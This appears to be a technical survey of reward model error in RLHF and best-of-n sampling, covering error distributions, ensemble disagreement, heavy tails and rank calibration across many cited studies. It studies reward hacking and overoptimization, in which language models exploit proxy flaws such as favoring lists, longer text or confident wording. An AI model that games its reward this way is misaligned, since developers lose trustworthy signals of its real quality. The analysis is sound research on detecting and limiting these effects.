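Researchers who use a gold model also choose how noisy to make the training labels, and this choice affects what the proxy can learn about the gold reward's unit. In one set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The formula would give the same rate if every pair of responses differed by 0.68 points. Close pairs are the most likely to flip, so the labels contain information about the size of the differences. Khalaf and colleagues instead added 25% label noise at random. If the noise doesn't depend on how close a pair is, the labels show which response is better but not by how much.

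Correctness checks leave less room for opinion, but they are coarse. A check of the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. It also has only two values, so the difference between the average proxy scores of correct and wrong answers sets the scale. If correct answers have a mean proxy score of 3 and wrong ones a mean of 1, one unit of gold reward is worth 2 points of proxy score. Regressing U on V gives the same scale.

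When V is a correctness check, the scores of wrong answers show the distribution of the error directly, because V is 0 for all of them. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above s against s. A straight line indicates an exponential tail, a curve that keeps getting steeper indicates a lighter tail, and a curve that flattens out indicates a heavy tail. This plot can reveal a heavy-tailed error that a measure of overall ranking accuracy would miss.

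For partial solutions, researchers often have a language model continue from the same point N times and use the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer as the gold reward. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating this procedure could give a different fraction. If the true chance of success is 50%, the fraction from eight continuations has a standard error of 0.18, so a proxy that correctly predicted 50% would seem to be wrong by about that much.

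Human ratings are closest to what developers usually want to measure, but raters are inconsistent. Suppose true quality has variance 1, the rater adds independent noise with variance 0.5, and the proxy equals true quality exactly. The measured error is then the rater's noise with its sign reversed, and its correlation with the rating is −0.58. The proxy would seem to overrate poor responses and underrate good ones, although it makes no errors. Averaging several independent ratings of each response reduces this effect but does not remove biases that the raters share.

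### Few published distributions

Few papers appear to publish distributions of the error itself. For reward models that score complete responses, no paper seems to report the mean, spread, skewness and tails of the proxy-minus-gold error together. Much of the evidence is indirect. For example, Kwa and colleagues infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) measures this error for process reward models, which score partial solutions. For each partial solution, it subtracts the estimated actual chance of success from the chance the model predicted, and it plots the differences as histograms. Before recalibration, nearly all the differences were positive, meaning the models overestimated the chance of success. They overestimated more when weaker language models wrote the solutions and when the problems were harder, such as those from the 2024 and 2025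 AIME competitions.

The paper describes these histograms as skewed to the right because little of the distribution lies on the left. This shows that the average error is positive, but it does not establish skewness around that average. Some right skew is also likely on hard problems regardless of the reward model. If the true chance of success is 5%, the error can be as high as 0.95 but no lower than −0.05. Because the error is bounded, its distribution also cannot have heavy tails.

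The overestimation is avoidable, since a model could correctly predict 5%. According to the paper, it occurs because process reward models estimate success without accounting for which language model will finish the solution. A weak model may fail to finish a half-written proof that a strong model would complete. Part of the error therefore comes from a mismatch between what the proxy estimates and what the gold reward measures. Recalibration brought the average error close to zero across different language models and datasets. One process reward model, ReasonEval, seemed fairly well calibrated before recalibration.

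Researchers more often summarize the errors with a single number. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. It also uses a version that counts only overestimates, and a calibration error that groups predictions into ten bins and compares each bin's predictions with its success rates.

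These numbers do not determine the shape of the distribution. An error of 0.1 on every response gives a Brier score of 0.01, and so does an error of 1 on one response in a hundred with no error on the rest. A constant error of 0.1 would not change which response best-of-n selects, but best-of-n would disproportionately select responses with the rare errors of 1. Sampling noise in the measured success rates also raises the Brier score. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, even a perfect prediction has an expected score of about 0.03.

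A larger average error does not always make training worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that scoring mediocre responses too low can speed up improvement, because the low scores steer the language model away from them.

Correctness checks provide partial information about the error's distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports the means and variances of reward scores separately for correct (V = 1) and incorrect (V = 0) responses. Correct responses had higher means, and incorrect ones often had larger variances. Apart from a shift and a change of unit, these are the means and variances of the error at each value of V.

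Ranking accuracy gives a rough estimate of the spread. If U and V are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the proxy ranks a fraction ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly. For the five proxies that Razin and colleagues trained, accuracies of 59% to 66% correspond to correlations of about 0.28 to 0.48. The standard deviation of the gold reward among responses with the same proxy score would then be 88% to 96% of its overall standard deviation, leaving most of the variation in quality unexplained. Because this estimate assumes a Gaussian distribution, it provides no evidence about skewness or tails.

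Measuring the full distribution would need little new data. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies on datasets of four sizes, with and without label noise, using four random seeds for each combination. This gave them proxy and gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million pairs of scores per proxy. They used them to plot the average gold reward at different sample sizes. The same data could show the distribution of errors for each prompt, and how much that distribution depends on the choice of scale.

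Another experiment used an artificial error. For 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, the proxy equaled the gold reward except among the top 5% to 20% of responses, where its order was reversed. This setup is useful for testing how a selection method handles a known error, but it doesn't show how real errors are distributed.

### Disagreement between reward models

Without a gold reward, researchers can train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. Penalizing responses on which the models disagreed reduced overoptimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it. Models from different pretraining runs made better ensembles than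 models that differed only in their fine-tuning, but some errors appeared in every model in an ensemble.

An identity shows how disagreement relates to error. For any response, once all the scores are on a common scale,

average squared error of the models = squared error of their mean score + variance of their scores.

Suppose five reward models score a response 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and its gold reward is 0. The average squared error is 4.004, but the variance of the scores is only 0.004, because the models agree closely and are all wrong by about 2 points. The variance between models is therefore a lower limit on the average squared error, which can be far higher.

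To see what disagreement misses, write each model's score as

U_i = V + B + E_i,

where B is the error that all the models share and E_i is specific to model i. Subtracting one model's score from another's leaves E_1 − E_2, so both V and B disappear. If B has variance 0.75 and each E_i has variance 0.25, all independent, disagreement suggests an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, when the real value is 1.

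Models that differ only in their random seed can easily share errors, because they learn from the same preference labels, including the mistaken ones, and start from the same pretrained network. If the labelers favored long answers, every model is likely to learn that preference. The seed mainly affects the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer, so disagreement between the models mostly reflects the randomness of training.

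Shared error also limits the benefit of averaging. With n models, the variance of the average score's error is Var(B) + Var(E_i)/n. In the example, averaging five models reduces the error's standard deviation from 1 to 0.89, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.87. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a policy optimized against the average of n reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n. That can happen only if the models' errors cancel out as n grows, which a shared bias would prevent.

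Disagreement between two models also shows only part of the error's shape. If E_1 and E_2 are independent and have the same distribution, their difference is always symmetric, even if each is strongly skewed. The excess kurtosis of the difference is half that of E_1. A histogram of the differences can therefore give some information about the tails of the model-specific error, but not about whether large errors are mostly overestimates.

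Comparing models with different pretrained bases can expose errors that models with the same base share. In the single-token experiment by Christian and colleagues, every pair of reward models was positively correlated, but their rankings differed substantially. Some of that disagreement could come from different training data or different criteria for a good answer. Where the models agree, they could be right or could share a bias.

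Separating these possibilities requires a gold reward. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with four seeds each, and the gold rewards for the same responses are known, so these proxies would allow a direct test. We could then use the identity above to calculate what proportion of the squared error is common to the four proxies in each group, and whether that proportion is higher among the top-scoring responses.

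## How the error depends on response quality

If the error X is independent of the gold reward V, a reward model is as likely to overrate a bad response by 2 points as a good one. In practice, the average error could differ between good and bad responses, or the errors could be more spread out for one group. A difference in spread is easy to overlook, as Kwa and colleagues' counterexample shows.

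There, V is standard normal, and only middling responses (V between −1 and 1) have any error, with mean zero and variance 4. Comparing the average errors of good and bad responses would reveal nothing wrong. The table shows the mean gold reward of responses above a minimum proxy score, alongside the values for an independent Gaussian error with the same overall variance:

| Minimum proxy score | Mean gold reward, counterexample | Mean gold reward, independent error |
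|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.77 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 5.41 |

When the error is independent of quality, stricter selection always finds better responses. In the counterexample, however, raising the minimum score from 1 to 4 cuts the average quality by more than half, because among responses that score above 4, middling ones with large errors outnumber excellent ones by nearly 600 to 1.

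Above a score of about 4, the average slowly recovers towards its limit of 1, because the better of the middling responses need less luck to pass.

### The argument from light tails

Open reward models have light-tailed scores, and Gao and colleagues observed a fall in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues infer from these two findings that real errors depend on quality, because the gold reward should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and unrelated to quality.

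Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors may contain features that people dislike but the proxy scores highly. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to confident language, and a language model trained to sound confident might stop expressing uncertainty when it lacks the answer. They propose looking for ways to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value.

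They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors. The second possibility is hard to rule out because the two groups of researchers studied different models.

Alternatively, the errors may have been light-tailed and independent but had an irregular shape, like the error of either 0 or 5 in the earlier example. The theorem describes what happens as the KL penalty approaches zero, so it does not rule out a temporary fall. The argument from light tails therefore makes dependence plausible but doesn't establish it. Directly comparing the errors on good and bad responses would provide stronger evidence.

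### Correct and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* makes this comparison for problems with checkable answers. The researchers used a public dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the responses: four from the Skywork series, RM-RB2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and RAMO.

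The paper reports means and variances for three combinations of dataset and language model. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. This table shows the variance for wrong answers divided by the variance for correct ones:

| Reward model | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | MATH, Llama-3-8B | MATH, Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
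| RM-RB2 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The choice of unit can make errors look correlated with quality, but it cannot explain these ratios, because changing the unit multiplies both variances by the same factor. If the errors had the same distribution for correct and wrong answers, every ratio would be close to 1. Most of the Pythia ratios are close to 1, but most of the Llama ratios are not. How much the errors depend on response quality therefore varies with the language model and the problems, even for a single reward model.

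#### Within problems or between them?

The paper does not state whether these variances are computed within each problem or pooled across all problems. Pooling could distort the ratios. Hard problems contribute mostly wrong answers and easy ones mostly correct answers, so differences between problems could inflate one variance more than the other.

The paper's other results suggest that each reported variance is an average of the variances within individual problems. The researchers fitted Gaussians to the scores for MATH with Pythia. The pass rates in a test of fit are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a separate fit for each of 128 problems. When a Gaussian is fitted to data with variance σ², the average log-likelihood per response is −½ log(2πeσ²). For RAMO's scores of wrong answers, the reported variance of 6.9 gives −2.38, and the paper reports −2.4. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, a variance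 of 20 gives −2.92, and the paper reports −2.9. If pooling responses across problems had inflated the variances by half, the reported log-likelihoods would be about 0.2 higher than the variances imply.

An appendix gives more direct evidence by comparing the two groups of answers problem by problem. Wrong answers had a lower mean and a larger spread in 71% of cases. Their spread was larger in about 80% of all cases, including those where they had the higher mean.

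#### Why wrong answers vary more

Incorrect responses can vary more in quality than correct ones. A solution with a mistake in the last line and a page of nonsense both have V = 0, but a sensible reward model gives the first a higher score. Some of the extra variance therefore reflects real differences in quality, which count as error only because V has two values. This makes no difference for best-of-n on a mathematics problem, because a nearly correct solution is still wrong if it is selected.

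Scores could also level off near the top of their range, which would bring the scores of correct answers closer together. Consistent with this explanation, the scores of correct answers on GSM8K had a skewness between −1.6 and −0.98 for five of the six reward models.

The scores of wrong answers were also left-skewed, with skewness between −1.2 and −0.41 on GSM8K. Much of their variance therefore comes from very low scores, and best-of-n selection never picks those answers. A larger variance is harmful only if it means more wrong answers score very high.

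### How well standard distributions fit

The researchers tested how well nine families of distributions fit the scores of correct and wrong answers, again for MATH with Pythia. They used the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions and gives extra weight to the tails. If a family were correct, a test at the usual 5% level would accept it for about 95% of problems.

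For wrong answers, the Gaussian passed on 45% of problems with Skywork-Llama-8B's scores, but only 23%, 20% and 9% with the three Skywork-Qwen models and 5% with RAMO. The skew-normal, which has one extra parameter for asymmetry, passed on 41% to 67% with the four Skywork models. For correct answers, the Gaussian passed on 40% to 47% with four of the six reward models.

The paper concludes that standard distributions describe the scores reasonably well. That seems too favorable to the Gaussian, which failed on most problems. The tests also appear to have used far fewer than 10,000 responses per problem. The reported fit statistics imply averages of about 300 wrong answers and 180 correct ones. Larger samples would probably lead to more rejections, so the larger number of wrong answers may partly explain their lower pass rate.

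### When wrong answers overtake correct ones

As in the earlier example of two Gaussians, wrong answers whose scores have a larger standard deviation are eventually selected almost every time, even if their mean score is lower. The paper estimates when this happens by comparing the highest score in each group.

The highest of n draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Use the subscript c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. The two maxima are equal when

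μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

The numerator is the squared lead of the correct answers, and the denominator depends on how much faster the best wrong score grows. Suppose correct answers lead by 1 point on average and have a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviation of wrong answers | n* from the formula | Responses needed in each group for equal expected maxima |
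|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 27 |
| 1.3 | 260 | about 1,400 |
| 1.2 | 270,000 | about 2 million |

The formula gives values that are too low because √(2 log n) overestimates the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 7, √(2 log n) is 1.97, but the expected maximum is 1.35. The researchers present n* as a rough scale for the crossover, not as the best number of samples.

The formula also leaves out the proportion of correct answers. If the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 and half the responses are correct, the expected maximum scores of correct and wrong answers cross at a total of about 54 responses. If 90% of the responses are correct, they cross at about 8,000.

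#### What the sensitivity means for prediction

Reducing the standard deviation of wrong answers from 1.5 to 1.2 multiplies n* by more than 36,000, because the squared difference is inside an exponential. Small errors in the estimated standard deviations therefore change n* greatly.

Suppose the true standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, and we estimate them from 180 correct answers and 300 wrong ones. The difference of 0.2 then has a standard error of about 0.07. An estimate of the difference that is one standard error too high gives an n* of about 860, while one that is one standard error too low gives about 18 trillion. Even with 5,000 answers in each group, estimates one standard error too high and too low give 47,000 and 2.4 million.

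Predictions of an early crossover are more reliable. If the true standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the same sample sizes of 180 and 300 give a range of about 4 to 17 samples for the crossover. We can therefore often tell that wrong answers will soon overtake correct ones, but we can rarely tell whether a distant crossover lies at thousands of samples or billions.

The paper's own figures have the same problem. On GSM8K, the reported means and variances imply an n* of 18 for RM-RB2 and about 10^17 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The variances for Skywork-Llama-8B, 22 and 28, are rounded. If the exact values were 21.6 and 28.4, n* would be about 10^13.

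A skewed distribution can make the prediction wrong altogether. Suppose correct answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Among wrong answers, 90% have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10% are failures that score 5 points lower on average. Together, the wrong answers have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so the formula predicts a crossover at about 6 samples. But the best wrong answer does not overtake the best correct one in the long run, because the failures add nothing to the upper tail.

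#### Accuracy as the number of samples grows

Wrong answers had the larger spread on most problems, but average accuracy still rose with n. From best-of-32 to best-of-8,192, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 39.5% with Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 31.5% to 34.3% with RM-RB2. This may be because most of the crossovers lie beyond 8,192 samples, or because most of the extra variance is in the lower tail.

On the subset of problems where the researchers identified reward hacking, accuracy with Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. This drop probably exaggerates the effect. They drew each sample of 8,192 from the same 10,000 responses, so more than half the samples contain the highest-scoring response, and accuracy on a problem depends heavily on whether that response is right.

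They also turned the formula into a stopping rule. It fits two Gaussians to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once n passes the estimated n*, but never before 32 responses. With a limit of 8,192, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the samples for four of the reward models above (all but RAMO and Skywork-Llama-8B). Among these, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for the three Skywork models and rose by 0.7 points for RM-RB2. The rule can work despite the formula's sensitivity because it acts only on small values of n*, which are easier to estimate.

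### Errors tied to length and format

A correctness check shows that errors differ between groups of answers, but not what causes them. Eisenstein and colleagues traced some errors to visible features of the text. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. They then optimized language models against single reward models and against ensembles of five, and tracked how the responses changed:

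| Task | Feature | In the training data | After optimizing against an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant dialogue | Answers containing a list | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | About 50% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Doubled |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Text copied from the post | Slightly more in preferred summaries | Doubled |
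| News summaries, rewarded for accuracy | Length and share of numbers | Not reported | Both fell rapidly |

Longer summaries and answers with lists aren't necessarily worse, so these changes alone don't measure the error. But a larger reward model's scores sometimes fell as optimization continued, and a separate language model judge found more such cases. The judge was not trained on the preference data, so it was less likely to share the reward models' mistakes.

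The effect of length depended on the task. Reward models trained on summary preferences scored long summaries higher, while those trained to detect factual errors scored short ones higher, perhaps because a short summary with no numbers makes fewer claims that could be false. The same length correction would therefore help on one task and hurt on the other.

These reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and current ones may have weaker or different biases. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), for instance, found that length explained little of the difference in scores between prompts. That result doesn't show how much length affects the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

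### Why a shared flaw breaks independence

Suppose a reward model gives every list 2 extra points, and each response also has a small error of its own. If we check one list and find it overrated by about 2 points, we should expect the next list to be overrated too. If the errors were independent, checking one response would not help us predict the error in the next.

Averaging over many responses reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If 100 lists each had an independent error with standard deviation 1, their average error would have a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging even a million lists would leave the 2-point bonus unchanged.

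This matters most for reinforcement learning, because a language model can learn to exploit errors that recur. An overrated phrase in one answer about tax law has little effect on answers to other questions, but a bonus for lists applies to every prompt, so training keeps reinforcing lists. Raising the share of answers with lists from 8% to 50% requires a KL divergence of only 0.61 nats if nothing else changes.

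A shared flaw also makes the error depend on quality if the flaw lowers quality. Suppose 8% of responses have a flaw that lowers the gold reward by 1 point and adds 2 points of error, so the proxy score rises by 1 point. Apart from the flaw, V is standard normal and the error is independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among responses with a proxy score above 3, 47% have the flaw, and the average gold reward is 1.87. If no responses had the flaw, that average would be 2.67.

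Some reward model errors are harmless until the language model overuses the feature they reward. In the dialogue data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a bonus for lists would look like noise unrelated to quality in a sample from the base policy. The bonus becomes harmful when the optimized model writes lists for questions that need only a sentence. An independence test on the base policy's responses could miss this kind of dependence between error and quality.

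Disagreement within an ensemble may also fail to reveal such errors. All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on held-out preference data, but two with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. Even so, they agreed in favoring lists and long summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization pushes the language model.

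### Reward models that predict their own uncertainty

If the error varies more for some responses than for others, a reward model could learn to predict how much. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a model with two outputs for each response, a mean r and a standard deviation s. They treat a person's opinion of the response as a draw from a Gaussian with these parameters. The probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

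Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the amount of noise, so a 60–40 split between judges must mean a small difference in score. In the Gaussian version, the same split could come from means that differ by 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1 for each response, or by 1.8, with a standard deviation of 5. In the second case, people have strong but conflicting opinions.

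Preference data alone cannot determine the size of these variances, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. This scaling doesn't change the ratio of one response's standard deviation to another's, so preferences can still provide some information about which responses are more divisive.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether it is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one. The corresponding standard normal quantiles are 1 and 0. The standard deviation is the distance between the thresholds divided by the difference between the quantiles, so s = 2/(1 − 0) = 2. The mean is r = −1 + 2 × 1 = 1.

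On four datasets with conflicting preferences, the method improved both reward modeling and the language models trained with it. The threshold labels came from an external reward model or a language model judge, so part of the improvement could come from this extra information rather than from modeling the variance. Any bias in the external scores would also carry over into the labels.

The predicted variance describes disagreement between people, not the reward model's error. People may disagree strongly about a joke even when the model correctly estimates its average appeal. Every judge may also prefer a fluent answer with a hidden factual mistake. The predicted variance would then be small, but the error would be large if the gold reward measures accuracy.

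Other methods estimate how uncertain the score is. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common design in which the model outputs a score and an uncertainty, and the upper and lower bounds are the score plus or minus a fixed multiple of that uncertainty. A developer can optimize the lower bound to avoid responses with uncertain scores. But because the bounds are symmetric, they can't show when a response is much more likely to be overrated than underrated.

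Differences between annotators add to this uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives the variance of an estimated reward when the model must also estimate how annotators differ. An extra term increases the variance because the same comparisons are used to estimate more unknowns. More data reduces this uncertainty but does not correct the annotators' shared preference for long answers.

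*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses predicted quantiles in training. It estimates how noisy each score is from the width of the interval between a low and a high quantile, and gives responses with wide intervals less influence on the language model. To find the variance in true quality within a group of responses, it subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the scores.

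This subtraction assumes that the error is uncorrelated with quality. In general,

variance of U = variance of V + variance of X + 2 × covariance of V and X.

Suppose V has variance 1, X has variance 0.5, and their covariance is −0.3 because the reward model tends to overrate worse responses. The scores then have a variance of 0.9, so subtracting 0.5 gives 0.4 instead of 1. The method would underestimate the variance in quality by 60%, even with a perfect estimate of the noise variance.

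Researchers could easily test all these uncertainty estimates on answers whose correctness is known. For most of the reward models in the GSM8K comparison, scores varied about three times as much among wrong answers as among correct ones. A model that predicts its own error variance should reproduce that difference without correctness labels. It should also assign high uncertainty to the wrong answers that score above most correct ones, since those are the errors that best-of-n selects.

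## True reward among the highest-scoring responses

Best-of-n usually selects a response from the top of the score distribution, so its results depend mostly on the true quality of the top-scoring responses. The rank calibration curve, Q(u), is the mean gold reward at each quantile u of a prompt's proxy scores. If the gold reward is a correctness check and Q(0.99) = 0.8, then 80% of responses at the 99th percentile are correct.

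### From the curve to best-of-n

When no two responses have the same score, best-of-n multiplies the base policy's probability of a response at quantile u by nu^(n−1), as in Faria and Smith's formula. Since the base policy's responses are spread evenly over the quantiles, averaging Q(u) with these weights gives

mean gold reward of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

This identity holds for Gaussian, skewed and heavy-tailed scores because it depends only on the responses' ranks. It also requires no assumptions about the error X.

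As n grows, the weight nu^(n−1) concentrates at the top of the curve. At n = 64, the chance that all the responses fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99^64, or 53%, so the highest-scoring response comes from above it 47% of the time. Gui and colleagues point out that a defect confined to the top percentile can therefore decide the outcome while barely changing the averages that reward model benchmarks report.

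For example, suppose Q(u) = u, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless:

| n | Mean gold reward without the flaw | Mean gold reward with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

Only 2% of random pairs include a response from the top 1%, so the flaw lowers ranking accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but it roughly halves the gold reward of best-of-64 sampling.

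The identity also gives the value of one more sample. A new response changes the result only if it scores higher than the best so far. The chance that the best of n lies below quantile u and the next response lies above it is u^n(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The value of the tenth sample therefore depends mainly on whether Q rises or falls near the 90th percentile, and the value of the hundredth on whether it rises or falls near the 99th.

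### When best-of-n declines

Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises throughout, more samples never lower the average true reward. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, best-of-n also has at most one peak, and it is safe to stop at the first n where another sample no longer raises the average.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a gold reward proportional to u^12(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, which it reaches at the 92nd percentile. The gold reward of best-of-n peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples and falls to 0.27 with 100.

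They derive a condition for the peak by setting the derivative of the identity to zero:

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

Increasing n gives more weight to responses above the quantile e^(−1/n) and less to those below it. At the n where true reward peaks, the gain from the first group offsets the loss from the second. The HedgeTune algorithm solves for this n using a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores.

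Khalaf and colleagues claim that, for any bounded gold reward, best-of-n can follow only four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or immediate decline. This claim is too broad. Suppose Q is 0 up to the 30th percentile, 1 from the 30th to the 90th, 0.5 from the 90th to the 99.9th, and 1.5 above that. The mean gold reward of best-of-n then rises to 0.84 at n = 3, falls to 0.55 at n = 38, and rises again to 1.13 at n = 1,000. Their proof fails because it applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The four patterns cover every case in which Q has at most one turning point.

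In their experiments with trained proxies, gold reward sometimes rose and then fell. When they tuned its strength, a softer version of best-of-n, which favors high-ranked candidates without always choosing the top one, reached the peak and avoided the later decline. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best strength was zero, which means choosing at random.

### How the error's tail determines the limit

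Very high scores can come from good responses or from large errors. Gui and colleagues work out which cause dominates when the gold reward is bounded and the error is independent of it.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, with V = 1 for correct answers and V = 0 for wrong ones. A correct answer needs an error of s − 1 to reach a score of s, while a wrong one needs an error of s. The chance that the answer is correct depends on how much rarer the larger error is. These are the chances for three error distributions, each with a scale parameter of 1:

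| Proxy score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The Gaussian and heavy-tailed columns match the pattern that Kwa and colleagues found for responses above a threshold. With Laplace error, each extra point of error reduces the probability density by the same factor, so higher scores stop being stronger evidence of high true reward.

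The same three outcomes hold for any bounded gold reward. As n grows, the gold reward of best-of-n approaches the best possible value if the error is Gaussian, a plateau between the average and the best if it is Laplace, and the base policy's average if it is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, if any n beats random choice, gold reward peaks at some finite n.

If the error's variance depends on quality, best-of-n instead approaches the quality level with the largest error variance, even when the error is Gaussian. The probability density of a Gaussian score s far above the mean is roughly e^(−s²/(2σ²)), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. A difference in σ changes the exponent in proportion to s², while a difference in gold reward changes it only in proportion to s, so the difference in σ always outweighs the difference in gold reward at extreme scores.

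### What the simulations show

In their main simulations, Gui and colleagues drew gold rewards uniformly between −1.73 and 1.73, giving a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They combined nine kinds of error with six correlations between proxy and gold reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 54 combinations, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 responses.

Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom each produced a statistically supported decline in true reward at all six correlations. There were no declines beyond these 24, and none with Gaussian or Laplace error.

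A better proxy delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, gold reward peaked at n = 12 and had fallen 0.50 by n = 512. At a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at n = 32 and fell 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and the same correlation, it peaked at n = 128 and fell only 0.02.

An error with 30 degrees of freedom is also heavy-tailed, but gold reward was still rising at n = 512. With ν degrees of freedom, the advantage over random choice eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom but 0.81 for 30. Reducing the second factor to 0.08 would take about 3 × 10³² samples, so nobody could sample enough responses to see the full decline that the theory correctly predicts.

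This limits the practical value of classifying tails as light or heavy. A heavy tail guarantees a decline at some n, but not necessarily at an n that a developer would use.

Gui and colleagues also simulated Gaussian errors with a standard deviation 7.4 times as large for the worst responses as for the best. At correlations from 0.5 to 0.8, gold reward peaked between n = 4 and n = 32, then fell by 0.60 to 1.94. The largest fall exceeded the distance from the average response to the best possible one, so best-of-512 was worse than random choice in that case. At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

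Uneven noise was harmless when it was equally large for the best and worst responses. The best responses then received most of the top scores because they were higher in quality.

### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues then used PPE, a public benchmark with 32 responses to each prompt, each marked correct or incorrect. Four language models wrote the responses. The five tasks are mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), Python programming (MBPP+) and following instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval). Thirteen reward models scored the responses for each task, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

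For each combination, they calculated the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the top 4 of 32 responses minus the share among all 32. It was negative in only six combinations, all on MBPP+:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
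| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |

For four of the six, a randomly chosen program was better on average than the highest-scoring of 32. Only Eurus-7B had a statistically supported rise followed by a fall.

In four of these six combinations, the reward model ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, and in the other two it barely did better than guessing. The reward models were therefore poor overall, not just among the highest-scoring responses. This is evidence that some reward models are bad at judging code, and that best-of-n makes the damage worse. For the other 59 combinations, the top-scoring responses were not worse than average.

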